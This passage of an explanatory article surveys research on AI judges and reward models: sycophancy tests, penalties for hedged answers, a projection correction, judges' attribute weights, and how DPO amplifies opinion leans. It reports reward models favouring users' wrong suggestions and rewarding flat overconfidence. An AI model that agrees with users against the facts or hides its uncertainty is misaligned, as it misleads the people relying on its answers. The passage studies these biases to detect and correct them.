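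To test for sycophancy, the team added a suggested answer to the user's question. They kept only questions on which the reward model had ranked the right answer first without a suggestion. An ideal model would never give the highest score to a wrong suggestion and always give it to a right one.

| Reward model | Favours the user's wrong answer | Favours the user's right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 24% | 96% |
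| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Allen AI, Llama 3.1 8B | 58% | Nearly 100% |
| DeBERTa, an older model | 63% | 60% |

Even the best model abandoned a correct ranking in about a quarter of cases because a user had suggested something else. A model trained on such scores could learn to agree with people rather than correct them.

The reward models also penalised expressions of doubt. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer reduced their accuracy by an average of 22.6 per cent. All five models scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it was hedged. This works against honesty, since a model's response should make clear when it doesn't have the answer.

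To test the effect of length, the team compared wrong answers to school mathematics problems with short and long correct answers. The older DeBERTa model favoured the long ones. Several newer models favoured the short ones and sometimes chose a short wrong answer over a long correct one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and appear to have overcorrected.

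Fein and colleagues propose a correction that needs no retraining. Just before a reward model calculates its score, it represents the answer as a long list of numbers, $h$. The team averages these lists for hedged answers and for direct ones, takes the difference and scales it to length one. This gives a direction, $p$, that represents hedging. They then remove that direction from every answer:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h - \alpha\,(p^\top h)\,p$$

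The term $p^\top h$ measures how much of the feature the answer has, and $\alpha$ sets how much of it to remove. If $h$ were (3, 4), $p$ were (1, 0) and $\alpha$ were 1, the result would be (0, 4), with the feature removed and the rest unchanged.

The method reduced the biases about length, and it reduced the penalty for hedging in all five models. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed between 69.3 and 70.1 per cent, compared with a baseline of 70.1. But each model needs its own setting. One test measured whether the reward model preferred high stated confidence for correct answers and low for wrong ones. Full removal raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for the larger Skywork model based on Qwen, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for the one based on Llama.

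The correction did not work well for sycophancy. Fein and colleagues could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without losing agreement with right ones or causing other problems, probably because the model represents "the user said this" and "this is correct" in overlapping ways. They did not train language models on these rewards, so how much of each bias a trained model would inherit is still unknown.

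### Whose priorities a judge applies

Two judges can disagree without either being wrong, for example when one answer is more detailed, the other is more sympathetic, and the choice depends on which quality matters more. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) separated what judges notice from how they weigh it. They had 21 AI judges compare 50,013 pairs of answers, both overall and on each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, correctness and empathy.

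After the team excluded two judges with severe position bias, pairs of judges that picked different winners still agreed on 85.9 per cent of attributes. In one case, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over two home-workout plans. All 19 rated the second plan more specific, and nearly all rated the first more insightful.

That average combines very different levels of agreement on harm and factual accuracy. When judges picked different winners, they still agreed on which answer was more harmful 91.5 per cent of the time, but they agreed on which was more factually accurate only 64.2 per cent of the time, where chance would be about 50. This suggests that replacing one judge with another would change labels for truthfulness much more than labels for harm, though agreement doesn't prove that the judges are right about harm.

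The team then estimated each judge's priorities with a logistic model:

$$P(\text{first answer wins}) = \sigma(b + w \cdot d)$$

Here $d$ records which answer has more of each attribute, $w$ holds the judge's weight for each attribute, and $b$ is a constant. Suppose the first answer is more correct, the second is more empathetic, and $b$ is zero. A judge that gives correctness a weight of 1 and empathy 0.5 prefers the first answer with a probability of 0.62. Swapping the weights lowers the probability to 0.38, even though the answers are the same. One real judge, Google's open model Gemma 3 27B, gave empathy more weight than correctness.

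Developers can change these priorities. Cao and colleagues kept each judge's attribute judgements but learned new weights for them from labels supplied with the data, which raised average agreement with held-out labels from 66.5 to 72.0 per cent. With the same six attributes, new weights worked better than a written rubric for three of four judges and about equally well for the fourth. A rubric lists the criteria, but the judge still decides how to trade them off. The principles in *Constitutional AI* have the same weakness, since words like "wise" and "polite" don't settle which response to prefer when the wiser one is blunt.

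The new weights can be no better than the labels they are based on. Cao and colleagues drew on human preferences, AI preferences and benchmark answers, which conflict with one another. Longer answers tended to win in one dataset and lose in another. Someone still has to decide which source to treat as the right standard.

### How training strengthens a lean

If a judge leans towards one group's opinions, the trained model may lean further that way. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used survey questions on which two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. They built training sets that varied one group's share of the answers from 0 to 100 per cent, in steps of 10, and trained three base models on them in several ways.

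Every model became more one-sided than its data on questions that the training had covered in different words. For example, if 70 per cent of the examples took one group's view, the model sided with that group on more than 70 per cent of the questions where it matched either group. The effect also appeared in the models' full probabilities, so picking the most probable option does not fully explain it. It was strong after fine-tuning on example answers and when DPO was the final stage, and weaker when the final stage was GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. Having the model reason before answering brought its views close to the proportions in the data.

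DPO was also poor at correcting a model that already favoured one group. Training on a balanced set left the model near where it started, and restoring balance after an extreme lean took a clear majority of opposing examples. The DPO formula helps to explain this. With equal numbers of labels each way, the loss is lowest when the margin is zero, so the model keeps the relative preferences of its reference copy. A second round of ordinary fine-tuning on roughly balanced answers did remove the lean.

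The opinions in this experiment came from surveys, not an AI judge. But a judge that sided with one group in 70 per cent of opinion pairs would create a similarly unbalanced training set. A developer might not notice, because few benchmarks include opinion questions.

### Written principles and unexamined priorities

The best argument for AI labels is that developers can state their criteria in a page of text. Bai and colleagues point out that nobody can read tens of thousands of human labels and summarise what a model learns from them. Outsiders can read 16 principles, object to one and propose another. The developer can then relabel the whole dataset without hiring anyone. An AI judge also applies the same instructions to every pair, while human annotators vary in skill and may have worked under different instructions, as Anthropic's did.

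An AI judge's consistency is also its main risk. Different annotators' habits partly cancel out, but a single AI judge can apply the same unexamined priority to 200,000 pairs, and publishing its prompt would not reveal that priority. Lee and colleagues warn that training could amplify such biases, and recommend that carefully trained human experts remain the standard in medicine, law and employment.

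Bai and colleagues chose their written principles in an improvised way for research, and thought that a wider group of people should develop such principles in future. They also saw a danger in the savings that make AI labels attractive, because developers who no longer need people to label answers may release models that few people have watched closely.
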